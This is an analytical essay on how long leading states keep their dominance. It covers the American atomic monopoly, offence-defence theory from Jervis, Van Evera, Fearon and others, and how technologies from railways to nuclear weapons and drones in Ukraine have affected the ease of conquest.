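During their monopoly, the Americans had fewer atomic bombs than most people realised. They had two at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 at the end of 1948 and 170 at the end of 1949. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman how small the stockpile was, and that none of the bombs was assembled. A team of specialists needed about two days to put one together. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

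Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1950 the commandant of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week, and the air force suspended him.

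Truman rejected preventive war. Many Americans would have found it repugnant, and there were also doubts about whether it would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not think it alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had already survived about ten times as many deaths in the war with Germany, and the United States had reduced its forces from about 12 million to about 1.5 million.

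American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Espionage was one reason they were wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed on information about it. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Soviet physicists were very good, and stolen designs could not solve one of their worst problems, a shortage of uranium. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

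The United States got surprisingly little out of its nuclear monopoly. While it lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin for almost a year, and Mao Zedong's armies won most of China. This is good evidence that being the only country with a powerful weapon does not automatically give a state control over its rivals. It is weaker evidence about what a government could have done if it had been more ruthless, or had had several thousand bombs and enough aircraft to deliver them.

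Atomic weapons have spread slowly since then, and only nine states have them today. But the monopoly ended as soon as one strong rival caught up.

### How much the ranking changes

Strong and weak states mostly don't become more equal over time, as they would if leads always wore away. Douglas Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) used CINC scores to compare pairs of states over time, and found that the initial distribution of capabilities between two states predicts the later distribution almost 80 percent of the time. Pairs of rivals are the exception and tend to converge towards parity.

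Some of this stability may come from flaws in the data. Only 21 percent of the urban population figures have an identifiable source. Researchers filled in most of the rest from other years or with statistical estimates, which smooths out real changes. States that lost their independence also drop out, so the data understate the most drastic changes.

The finding is still believable because most pairs of countries are like France and Luxembourg, which no plausible difference in policy would make equal. The average country poses little threat to a leading state, but a few are large enough to compete with it, and those few also have the most reason to catch up.

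Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) is about those few. Kennedy argues that economies grow at different rates and that military power eventually follows wealth. Between 1880 and 1913, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23 to 14 percent, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 percent. Even a modest difference in growth is enough if it lasts. If the leader's economy is twice as large as a rival's, and the rival's grows two percentage points faster each year, the rival draws level after about

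ln 2 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 35 years

Kennedy also describes "imperial overstretch". A state takes on commitments around the world when it is rich and must keep paying for them after its relative wealth has declined. It cannot invest the money it spends on defending them, so its growth slows further.

Gilpin's account of decline is similar, but it puts more emphasis on the spread of the leader's military and economic techniques to other states. Meanwhile, the cost of protecting the leader's position keeps rising. But Gilpin did not think this prevented dominance from arising. As Kaufman and colleagues point out, he believed that in every known civilisation one state had tended to unify the system under its rule. In farming societies, more land meant more wealth and more soldiers, so conquest often paid for itself.

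Neither theory helps much in predicting when a leader will decline. Many readers in 1987 took Kennedy's book as a warning that the United States was about to decline as Britain had, with Japan as the likely beneficiary. The United States produced about a quarter of the world's output, measured at market exchange rates, in both 1980 and the early 2020s. Japan's share is much smaller than it was in 1987. China's rise since then fits Kennedy's argument better.

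Kennedy and Gibler can both be right. A country's place in the world usually changes slowly, but the leading country stays first only if it stays ahead of a few others, and one large, fast-growing country is enough to end its lead.

### How long first rank has lasted

How long a lead lasts depends on what counts as leading. The economist Charles Kindleberger looked at who kept the world economy stable, and Goldstein's *Long Cycles* (1988) reports Kindleberger's dates as 1815 to 1913 for Britain and 1945 onwards for the United States. According to Wilkinson's *The Power Configuration Sequence*, Immanuel Wallerstein saw history since 1618 as an alternation between hegemony and periods with several great powers. He set a higher standard than Kindleberger and gave shorter periods, 1815 to 1873 for Britain and 1945 to 1967 for the United States. The United States still has the most powerful armed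 forces in the world, nearly sixty years after Wallerstein's end date.

| Leading state | Where it led | Approximate period | How its lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria | Near East | 740–612 BC (130 years) | Babylonians and Medes destroyed it together |
| Persia | Near East | 539–331 BC (210 years) | Alexander of Macedon conquered it |
| Rome | Mediterranean | 168 BC–AD 400 (nearly 600 years) | Civil wars, then invasions in the west |
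| Han dynasty | China | 202 BC–AD 220, with a break (400 years) | Rebellion and rival generals |
| Napoleonic France | Continental Europe | 1807–12 (5 years) | Defeat in Russia, then a coalition |
| Britain | Sea power, trade and finance | 1815–1913 (98 years) | Faster growth elsewhere, then two world wars |
| United States | Much of the world | Since 1945 (about 80 years so far) | – |

The table includes only states that reached the top, so it doesn't show how often others tried and failed. The older empires also each led only one region. But these cases show that a lead can last for centuries, and that coalitions of frightened rivals ended only some of those leads.

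The two longest-lived empires made good use of the people they conquered. Rome demanded soldiers from its Italian allies instead of regular tribute. When Hannibal destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, some allies changed sides, but most did not, and Rome kept raising new armies until it won. Over the next four centuries it extended citizenship to the Italians and eventually to nearly all the free inhabitants of the empire.

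Qin was much better at conquering than at ruling. It kept expanding after 221 BC and imposed such heavy taxes, labour and military service that rebellions broke out across the country when the First Emperor died. The dynasty was gone by 206 BC. The Han dynasty, which replaced it, kept much of Qin's administration and lasted about four hundred years.

Britain lost first place to the United States, which it had largely stopped opposing. By the end of the nineteenth century the United States had the larger economy and was building a modern navy, but Britain was more worried about Germany, which was closer. In 1901 Britain agreed to let the United States alone build and control a canal across Central America, and over the next few years it withdrew most of its warships from the western Atlantic.

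## Offence-defence theory: the view that ease of attack decides

Britain could safely give way to the United States in 1901 partly because an ocean lay between them. It had no such protection from Germany. Britain's fleet did not put Germany at risk of conquest, but the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that if the German fleet ever became superior to Britain's, "the German Army can conquer this country".

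Offence-defence theorists think that differences like this in how easy it is to attack explain a good deal of the historical record.

### The security dilemma

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the theory's best-known source, starts with states that only want to keep what they have. They arm to protect themselves, but many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a navy to protect its trade, but that navy could also blockade any other country with a coast.

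Jervis compares states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. If they all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who distrusts the others will chase the rabbit before they can. A hunter who will starve without a meal that day may chase it even if he trusts them. Similarly, a state that a surprise attack could destroy cannot wait to find out what its neighbour intends.

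The danger therefore depends on how easy it is to attack. Jervis says offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides this into two questions.

The first question is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that can attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. If 50 cents is enough, a state can answer a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival can answer that with $25 million, and the race soon dies down.

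The second is whether it is better for states to strike first or to wait, given the forces they already have. This mainly affects crises. Bombers on open airfields create a strong reason to strike first, because the side that does so can destroy the other's planes on the ground, whatever they cost to build.

States' ability to tell offensive forces from defensive ones also matters. During the Cold War, land-based nuclear missiles could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so each side had reason to worry when the other built more. Missiles on submarines could not find and sink other submarines. Jervis argued that if both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

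Combining ease of attack with the ability to tell forces apart gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | There is a security dilemma, but peaceful states can often all be safe |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and preparations for it give some warning | Doubly stable |

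Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right of the table, where attacking is usually harder than defending but the armies that support fortresses can also advance. In his view, Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders had seen Bismarck win quickly and expected the next war to be similar. But Jervis also writes that the period would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood what machine guns and trenches could do. The same period therefore falls in opposite corners of the table, depending on whether we classify it by its weapons or by what people believed about them. This is a problem for the theory, because its appeal is that it explains behaviour by weapons and terrain.

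### Why easy conquest makes war likelier

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) gives ten reasons why war is more likely when conquest is easy. By "easy" he means easier than usual, since he thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence.

The first three are about expansion. Aggression is easier and succeeds more often, which tempts even fairly peaceful states. States with borders they cannot defend also expand to make themselves safer, for example by seizing a mountain range or a source of raw materials. States resist each other's expansion more fiercely, because a rival can use a small gain to make a larger one.

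Two more are about timing. The first is that striking first gains a state more when conquest is easier. Suppose a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If an attacker needs three to one to conquer, neither side could conquer the other before or after the attack. If it needs only 1.5 to one, the state that struck first has gone from being open to conquest to being able to conquer its opponent. Likewise, easier conquest gives a state that expects to fall behind more reason to fight while it is still ahead.

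Diplomacy also gets worse. States more often act without warning and dare others to reverse what they have done. They negotiate less, because breaking an agreement brings a larger reward and being cheated does more damage. They keep more secrets, so their rivals misjudge how strong they are. Finally, states build up their arms faster, and they adopt more offensive plans, which make conquest easier still.

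Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789, and concluded that it did well. He found that beliefs about the balance mattered even more than the actual balance. But he counts diplomacy as part of the balance, so defence is stronger when other states are ready to help a victim of attack. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects that the explanation in an earlier version of Van Evera's argument depended almost entirely on whether Britain and Bismarck's Germany were balancing against aggressors. If diplomacy is included, the claim that strong defence causes peace comes close to saying that war is less likely when states try to prevent it.

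### What the balance measures

Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, advised scholars to stop looking for a single definition and accept that they have several theories. Three definitions are especially common.

- Lynn-Jones himself had earlier defined the balance as the amount a state must invest in offence to offset a rival's investment in defence. In this version, only technology changes the balance.
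- Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces.
- Van Evera offers two measures: the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, and the advantage in resources it would need for a given chance of success.

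Suppose a state has spent $1 million on defence, and an attacker must spend at least $3 million to overcome it. The first two definitions both give a balance of three to one in favour of defence. The answer to Jervis's question about spending is that about 33 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack.

Van Evera's probability depends on what happens when both sides have $1 million. The attack would probably fail, but the ratio alone does not give the odds. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) gives a formula that puts the attacker's chance at 25 percent, if "just overcome" means an even chance of winning.

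The definitions produce different results when the situation changes. If mountains along the border mean the attacker needs $5 million, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio rises to five, but Lynn-Jones's stays at three because the weapons are the same. If an ally instead promises the defender another $2 million of forces, the attacker faces $3 million of forces and needs $9 million. By Van Evera's second measure, the attacker now needs nine times the defender's own resources, but the cost ratio between the opposing forces is still three.

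Glaser and Kaufmann count five things into the balance:

- **Technology.** Mobility tends to help attackers, and firepower tends to help defenders.
- **Geography.** Seas, mountains and long distances slow an attacker down.
- **Force size.** If there are more troops for each kilometre of front, an attacker finds fewer gaps to break through.
- **Nationalism.** People usually fight harder for their own country, and they make it expensive to occupy.
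- **How easily conquest pays.** Attack is easier if the conqueror can use captured factories and recruits in its next campaign.

They hold each side's total resources and skill fixed, and assume that both sides choose the best available strategy. They leave out alliances and the advantage of moving first. Because skill is held fixed, the balance would still be three to one even if better officers let the attacker in the example win with $2 million.

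The distinction between the offence-defence balance and the balance of power matters for cases such as the fall of France in 1940. Many people take it as proof that tanks favoured attack, and Bressler and colleagues count Germany's tank doctrine as a shift towards offence. Fearon argues that an innovation only one side has mastered changes the balance of power instead. When both sides in Cold War Europe had large tank forces, analysts generally thought that defence had the advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann's approach avoids confusing the two balances, but it depends on how a war between two perfectly run armies would have gone, which nobody can observe.

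### What this implies for dominance

Suppose the leading state can spend $12 billion on its forces and a neighbour can spend $10 billion. Each can put the whole sum into either attack or defence.

| Attack needed to overcome $1 of defence | Leader needs, to conquer the neighbour | Neighbour needs, to conquer the leader | Who can conquer whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $30 billion | $36 billion | Neither can |
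| $1.10 | $11 billion | $13.2 billion | Only the leader can |
| $0.80 | $8 billion | $9.6 billion | Whoever attacks first |

When attack is expensive, the leader's extra $2 billion is not enough to conquer the weaker state. When attack costs only slightly more than defence, a lead of a fifth is enough. If the leader can then use half of its neighbour's resources, it has $17 billion (ignoring its losses) and can conquer any state that spends up to about $15 billion on defence. In the last row, the leader is not safe despite its lead. Such cases must be very rare if Van Evera is right that conquest is almost never easier than defence.

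A defence advantage protects the leading state as well as weaker ones. The leader can go on getting richer in safety, so it may stay in first place for a long time without conquering anyone. Defence can also protect a conqueror's gains. In 1914 Germany overran most of Belgium and part of northern France, and its trenches then made its army very hard to push out.

Easy attack makes dominance easier to reach but harder to keep while a serious rival remains. Jervis expects states to grow and shrink quickly in a "doubly dangerous" world, where attack has the advantage and offensive preparations look the same as defensive ones. He also expects them to find it hard to keep their position without trying to expand. Balancing may fail in such a world because a war can be decided before allies join. In 1870 Napoleon III thought he had time to bring Austria into his war with Prussia, but he was a prisoner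 within seven weeks.

### Attack and conquest since 1800

Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, tested the theory on great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She used the technology of each period to identify whether offence, defence or deterrence was dominant. Deterrence is a separate category because nuclear weapons let the victim of an attack destroy the attacker in return, but don't stop the attack itself. Technology was a significant predictor of both attack and conquest among these states.

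This is some of the better evidence for the theory, because it does not rely on the First World War alone. But great powers are rarely conquered, and most of the cases since 1800 occurred in the Napoleonic Wars or the Second World War, so even a study that covers 198 years has few independent cases. Some scholars also doubt that new technology shifts the balance at all.

Fearon came to nearly the opposite conclusion about how often great powers fight. He judged the offence-defence balance from the wars themselves, reasoning that defence must be strong if wars are long and indecisive, and offence must be strong if they are short and end in crushing victories. He then compared two periods, leaving out the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon.

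| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Wars with at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
| Median length of those 32 and 18 wars | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in them | 152,000 | 38,620 |

In the earlier period, armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses. Frederick the Great thought that the most a prince could expect from a run of victories was a small frontier town or some land that would not repay its cost. By Fearon's measure, defence was stronger then, but great powers fought one another more than three times as often as in the later period.

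The measure has a weakness, because governments may have become more careful after 1815 and started only the wars they expected to win quickly. Wars would then look short and decisive even if attack had not become easier in general. The great powers had also just been through more than twenty years of war and had begun to settle some of their disputes at congresses.

Fearon also reports two facts that support the usual theory. Great powers have not fought a major war against each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Neighbours have more to quarrel about, but distance also makes attack harder.

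### Why leaders may fear a decisive war

Fearon suggests that easy attack can also discourage war, because it makes the outcome of war more extreme. A ruler who might lose only a province when defence is strong could lose everything when armies can move fast and destroy each other.

In his numerical example, two states share a region. If attack is strong, a war gives each state an equal chance of getting all of the territory or none. If defence is stronger, there are three equally likely results: all, none or half. Each state gets half the territory on average in both cases. But the states dislike risk, which Fearon represents by making the value of a share *x* equal to its square root. The value of war to each state is then

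strong attack: (√0 + √1) ÷ 2 = 0.50

strong defence: (√0 + √1 + √0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.57

Squaring these values gives the guaranteed share of the territory that each state would accept instead of fighting, which is 25 percent when attack is strong and 32 percent when defence is strong. Both states therefore prefer peace if one state's share is between 25 and 75 percent when attack is strong, or between 32 and 68 percent when defence is strong. The range of peaceful settlements is about 30 percent narrower when defence is strong.

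The example leaves out other effects of easy attack that narrow the range. Quick wars usually cost less, and striking first may bring a larger reward. Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but replies that very few policymakers are known to have said that strong offence was a reason to be careful. The objection is fair, but the argument could still be right if leaders acted on this fear without saying so.

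### Why the middle may be worst

Bressler and colleagues accept that easy attack makes war likelier, but argue that it does not always leave states worse off. In their model, two identical states decide how much of their income to spend on arms and then whether to attack. If neither attacks, they face the same choice again in the next period. If they fight, the loser disappears and the winner takes what it had. If the attacker has *A* units of arms and the defender has *D*, the attacker's chance of winning is

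*mA* ÷ (*mA* + *D*)

The number *m* measures the strength of offence. When *m* is 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, as in the $3 million example. When it is 1, neither side has an advantage.

If *m* is very low, attacks rarely succeed. A small army deters the other state, and both can spend most of their income on other things. As *m* rises, each state has to spend more to deter the other. Peace lasts for a while, but it becomes so expensive that a war to end the spending for good starts to look attractive. Eventually no amount of arms can deter an attack, and the states fight.

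Once they are going to fight anyway, stronger offence can make them better off.

| *m* | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Gain in that chance from 1 percent more arms | Expected number of military operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.09 points | 10 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.19 points | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 points | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.19 points | 1.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.09 points | 1.1 |

Extra arms make the most difference when *m* is 1. As offence strengthens beyond that point, the result depends more on who attacks and less on who has the larger army, so the states spend less on arms. States that cared about the distant future as much as the present would spend everything they had on winning, whatever the value of *m*. Stronger offence also shortens wars. Each operation has a probability of 1 ÷ (*m* + 1) of ending in stalemate, and every stalemate leads to another operation, so the expected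 number of operations is (*m* + 1) ÷ *m*.

Welfare (the two states' combined payoffs over time) therefore follows a U shape. It is highest when defence is very strong, lowest somewhere in the middle, and recovers some of the loss when offence is very strong, partly because the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the difference in scale. In 1805 he attacked Austria with the army he already had, about 210,000 men, and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia was harder to attack because it was larger and poorer, so in 1812 he spent months assembling an army three times the size of any he had led before. He lost most of it. In the model a defeated state never comes back, but Austria fought Napoleon again in 1809.

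Japan fits the theory better. Hundreds of warlords fought one another for more than a century, until three successive leaders with large permanent armies unified the country by 1600. Some 250 years of peace followed. Bressler and colleagues give much of the credit to siege cannon, although Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the second of the three leaders, won several of his best-known sieges by starving or flooding the defenders. Bressler and colleagues also credit better siege weapons for Qin's conquest of China. Hui puts more weight on Qin's reforms and its skill at breaking up alliances, neither of which Glaser and Kaufmann would count as an offence advantage.

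The model also leaves out much of what makes conquest difficult, such as third states that might join the war and a population that might resist the winner. The loser's payoff is zero after its defeat, so the average payoff can rise even though one of the two states has ceased to exist. The result also depends on the winner gaining from war. If war is so destructive that even a state certain of victory would end up worse off, as it might be with nuclear weapons, neither state attacks, however strong offence is.

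The states in the model know exactly how strong offence is, but real governments often overestimate it. Japan invaded Korea in 1592, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, all expecting a quick victory, but the shortest of these wars lasted almost four years.

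## Whether new technology has ever moved the balance

Governments that expect an easy conquest often count on a new weapon to achieve it. Some scholars think offence-defence theorists also overestimate the effect of new weapons, because these have seldom made conquest easier or harder for long.

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, looked at four developments since 1850: railways, the new rifles and artillery of the late nineteenth century, the tank, and nuclear weapons. According to the usual theory, railways and tanks should have helped attackers, and the other two should have helped defenders. Lieber argues there and in a later book, *War and the Engineers* (2008), that the record doesn't fit this pattern.

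Railways have helped both offence and defence, so it is hard to tell whether they moved the balance. Prussia used them to assemble its armies quickly in 1866 and 1870, and won both wars. But in September 1914 France used them to move troops from its eastern border towards Paris in time to stop the Germans at the Marne. By then the Germans had marched well beyond their own working railways, because the retreating Belgians and French had blown up bridges and tunnels.

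Firepower didn't reliably protect defenders either. In 1870 the French infantry had a rifle with about twice the range of the Prussian one. France still lost, and Prussia's superior artillery, which counts as defensive under the theory, did much of the damage.

Lieber concedes that "technology can occasionally favor offense or defense". He concludes more firmly that beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether states go to war. But dominance depends more on who can conquer whom, and some weapons could have greatly changed that even if he is right about beliefs.

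Reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Damon Coletta objects that Lieber separates equipment from the doctrine and organisation that armies build around it. Lieber does this partly because equipment is easier to measure, and partly because he thinks powerful armies soon find the best use for what they have. Biddle would agree that equipment alone explains little, but for nearly the opposite reason, because he thinks many armies never master the modern system. In his account, new weapons have made little difference between armies that have mastered it, but have widened the gap between those armies and the rest.

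Fearon doubts that anyone can work out the balance by adding up weapons, because there is no common unit for comparing, say, faster trains with faster-firing rifles. He also describes a shift that had nothing to do with weapons. In the seventeenth century, a king had to pay for his army from the treasury while it was at home, but abroad it could live largely by plunder. Louis XIV remarked before his war with Spain in 1667 that sending his army into Spanish territory would be more convenient than feeding it at his subjects' expense. Attackers lost this advantage over the next two centuries as governments organised proper supply systems.

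### Trenches, 1914–18

Van Evera argues that a "cult of the offensive" spread through Europe in the decades before 1914 and was a principal cause of the First World War. In his account, generals glorified attack and civilians assumed that it had the advantage. Lieber disagrees in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), arguing that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and started one anyway because they wanted to dominate the continent.

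The fighting on the Western Front seems to support the theory, whatever the leaders believed. The line barely moved between the end of 1914 and the spring of 1918. In the Battle of the Somme in 1916, the Allies advanced about 11 kilometres in 141 days, or roughly 80 metres a day, and the two sides together suffered about a million casualties.

The same weapons produced different results in eastern Europe. In May 1915 German and Austro-Hungarian forces broke through the Russian line at Gorlice, and by autumn they had pushed the Russians back several hundred kilometres. Serbia fell later that year and most of Romania the next. The Eastern Front was about twice as long as the Western Front and had fewer soldiers per kilometre, so attackers could find gaps. Machine guns and artillery gave defenders a large advantage mainly where there were enough troops to fill the trenches.

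Biddle attributes the breakthroughs of 1918 to the better methods armies had learned, but their weapons had changed too. According to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, improved aircraft reached the front every six months, and the best fighter of spring 1917 was an easy target a year later. Tanks were less decisive than people often suppose. The British attacked at Amiens on 8 August 1918 with more than 400 tanks, but only six were fit for action four days later.

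The war is therefore decent evidence that technology can shift the balance on a crowded front for years. It is also evidence that the same weapon can have different effects in different places.

### France, 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Germany had fewer tanks than France, about 2,400 against more than 3,000, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour and larger guns, although many people attribute the German victory to the tank.

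The Germans concentrated their tanks in ten armoured divisions with good radios and sent seven of those divisions through the Ardennes, a hilly, wooded region where the French had placed some of their weakest troops. France had sent its best reserve army towards the Netherlands, so it had very little left to stop the Germans once they crossed the river Meuse.

Tanks did not consistently favour attack once armies had learned to use them. Before the German attack at Kursk in July 1943, the Soviet army spent months laying mines and placing anti-tank guns in successive belts. More than 2,000 German tanks and assault guns attacked, but they advanced no more than about 40 kilometres at any point. A year later in Belarus, a much larger Soviet force broke through the German line and advanced more than 400 kilometres in about six weeks.

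This suggests that tanks did more to increase the gains from a breakthrough than to make breakthroughs easier. In 1918 the Germans had broken through on foot but outrun their artillery and food supplies. Fearon points out that an innovation can make both total victory and total defeat more common without helping attackers more than defenders, so the balance, strictly defined, would stay the same.

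The case also counts against Lieber's assumption that powerful armies quickly find the best use for new equipment. France had one of the strongest armies in the world and more than twenty years to work out how to use tanks, yet Germany used them better. The German lead in tank warfare was temporary, but it lasted long enough for Germany to defeat a great power.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a real shift in the balance. Ordinarily a weak state has to stop an invading army to avoid conquest. If it has nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, it only has to be able to destroy some of the invader's cities afterwards. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both superpowers had such forces, neither could win a war between them, so a lead in the number of weapons mattered little. The American economy is perhaps a thousand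 times the size of North Korea's, but a few dozen North Korean warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous.

No state has conquered a nuclear-armed one, but some have attacked one over smaller stakes. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in occupied territory in 1973, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine captured part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Nuclear weapons seem to protect a state's survival very well but its other interests much less well, since few opponents believe it would start a nuclear war over those interests.

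This protection depends on the weapons surviving. States protect their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, by hiding them, and by having many of them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that better accuracy and sensors are making survival harder. The Belfer Center's summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

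If an attacker fires two warheads at each silo, and each warhead destroys its target with probability *p*, the chance that a given silo survives is (1 − *p*)².

| | *p* = 9% (1985) | *p* = 90% (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Average survivors out of 200 silos | 166 | 2 |
| Chance that none of the 200 survives | Practically zero | 13% |
| Average survivors out of 20 silos | 17 | 0.2 |
| Chance that none of the 20 survives | Practically zero | 82% |

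The calculation assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently and that the defender doesn't launch its missiles before they arrive. It also leaves out hidden weapons, which are harder to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. But Lieber and Press say that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made mobile missiles easier to find, and that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They expect strong states to keep their forces safe while weaker ones struggle to do so. If so, nuclear weapons, the technology that did most to protect weak states from strong ones, are becoming less reliable for the weakest states.

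*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) describes a more optimistic view, in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. In the example with 20 silos, the attacker still has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one city. That risk would probably deter almost any government in peacetime, but perhaps not one that already expected the other side to launch.

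Since 2017 people have argued about whether AI will make hidden forces easier to find. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that better sensing and data processing would probably let navies detect submarines in most circumstances by the 2050s. Edward Geist replied in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will also help the side that is hiding, for example by producing convincing decoys and false signals.

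Geist's argument seems stronger for the near future. A defender only has to keep a few weapons hidden, so an attacker has to find almost all of them at about the same time. Governments would keep a breakthrough in detection secret, so public evidence of it might arrive very late.

Weapons kept in the open are already at risk from much weaker opponents. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases, destroying about ten aircraft, most of them bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. The attack did not damage Russia's submarines or land-based missiles.

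### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of whether a new weapon can change the balance on land. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has measured how fast the front line moved in the main offensives. The table combines its figures for 2022 and 2023, as Defence Matters reports them, with those in its *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026) and *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026).

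| Offensive | Attacker | Dates | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv | Ukraine | September 2022 | 7,400 |
| Kherson | Ukraine | August–November 2022 | 590 |
| Robotyne | Ukraine | June–August 2023 | 90 |
| Chasiv Yar | Russia | February 2024–January 2026 | 15 |
| Pokrovsk | Russia | February 2024–January 2026 | 70 |
| Huliaipole | Russia | November 2025–January 2026 | 297 |
| Kostiantynivka | Russia | August 2025–June 2026 | 50 |
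| Oleksandrivka | Ukraine | January–June 2026 | 90 |

CSIS concludes that the war in Ukraine "heavily favors the defender". This has held back Russia, the larger side, and also makes it hard for Ukraine to retake the fifth of its territory that Russia occupies.

Drones only partly explain why the front in Ukraine moves slowly. Attacks had already slowed to 90 metres a day at Robotyne in 2023, when minefields and fortifications were the main obstacles and small attack drones were much less common. The front's speed has changed little since then.

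Drones have had a clearer effect on movement near the front. CSIS cites some estimates that they now cause more than 90 percent of Russian casualties. They make movement difficult across a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres wide. The Institute for the Study of War, another American research group, reports in *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) that neither side has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front. Russian soldiers mostly advance in groups of one to three, hide, and try to gather behind Ukrainian positions.

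CSIS estimates that Russia suffered about 1.4 million casualties between February 2022 and June 2026, including 400,000 to 450,000 deaths, and that Ukraine suffered 525,000 to 625,000 casualties. It also estimates that Russia lost nearly eight soldiers for each Ukrainian in the first half of 2026, compared with two or three for much of the war. A modest error in the Ukrainian totals would change the 2026 ratio a lot, because those totals rose by only about 25,000 in those six months and each has a range of 100,000.

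Drones can also help attackers. Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, gives them much of the credit for Ukraine's recapture of about 200 square kilometres in five days in February 2026. Ukraine used longer-range drones to hit air defences and supply trucks far behind the front. In March, its armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions, according to ISW. Russia's average gains fell from 9.8 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026. But Ukraine has not turned these successes into a large breakthrough. In November 2026 the front moved so little that sources disagree about who gained ground. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite an ISW estimate of a Russian net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, while Kostenko (2026),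 in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, reports that Ukraine regained 88.

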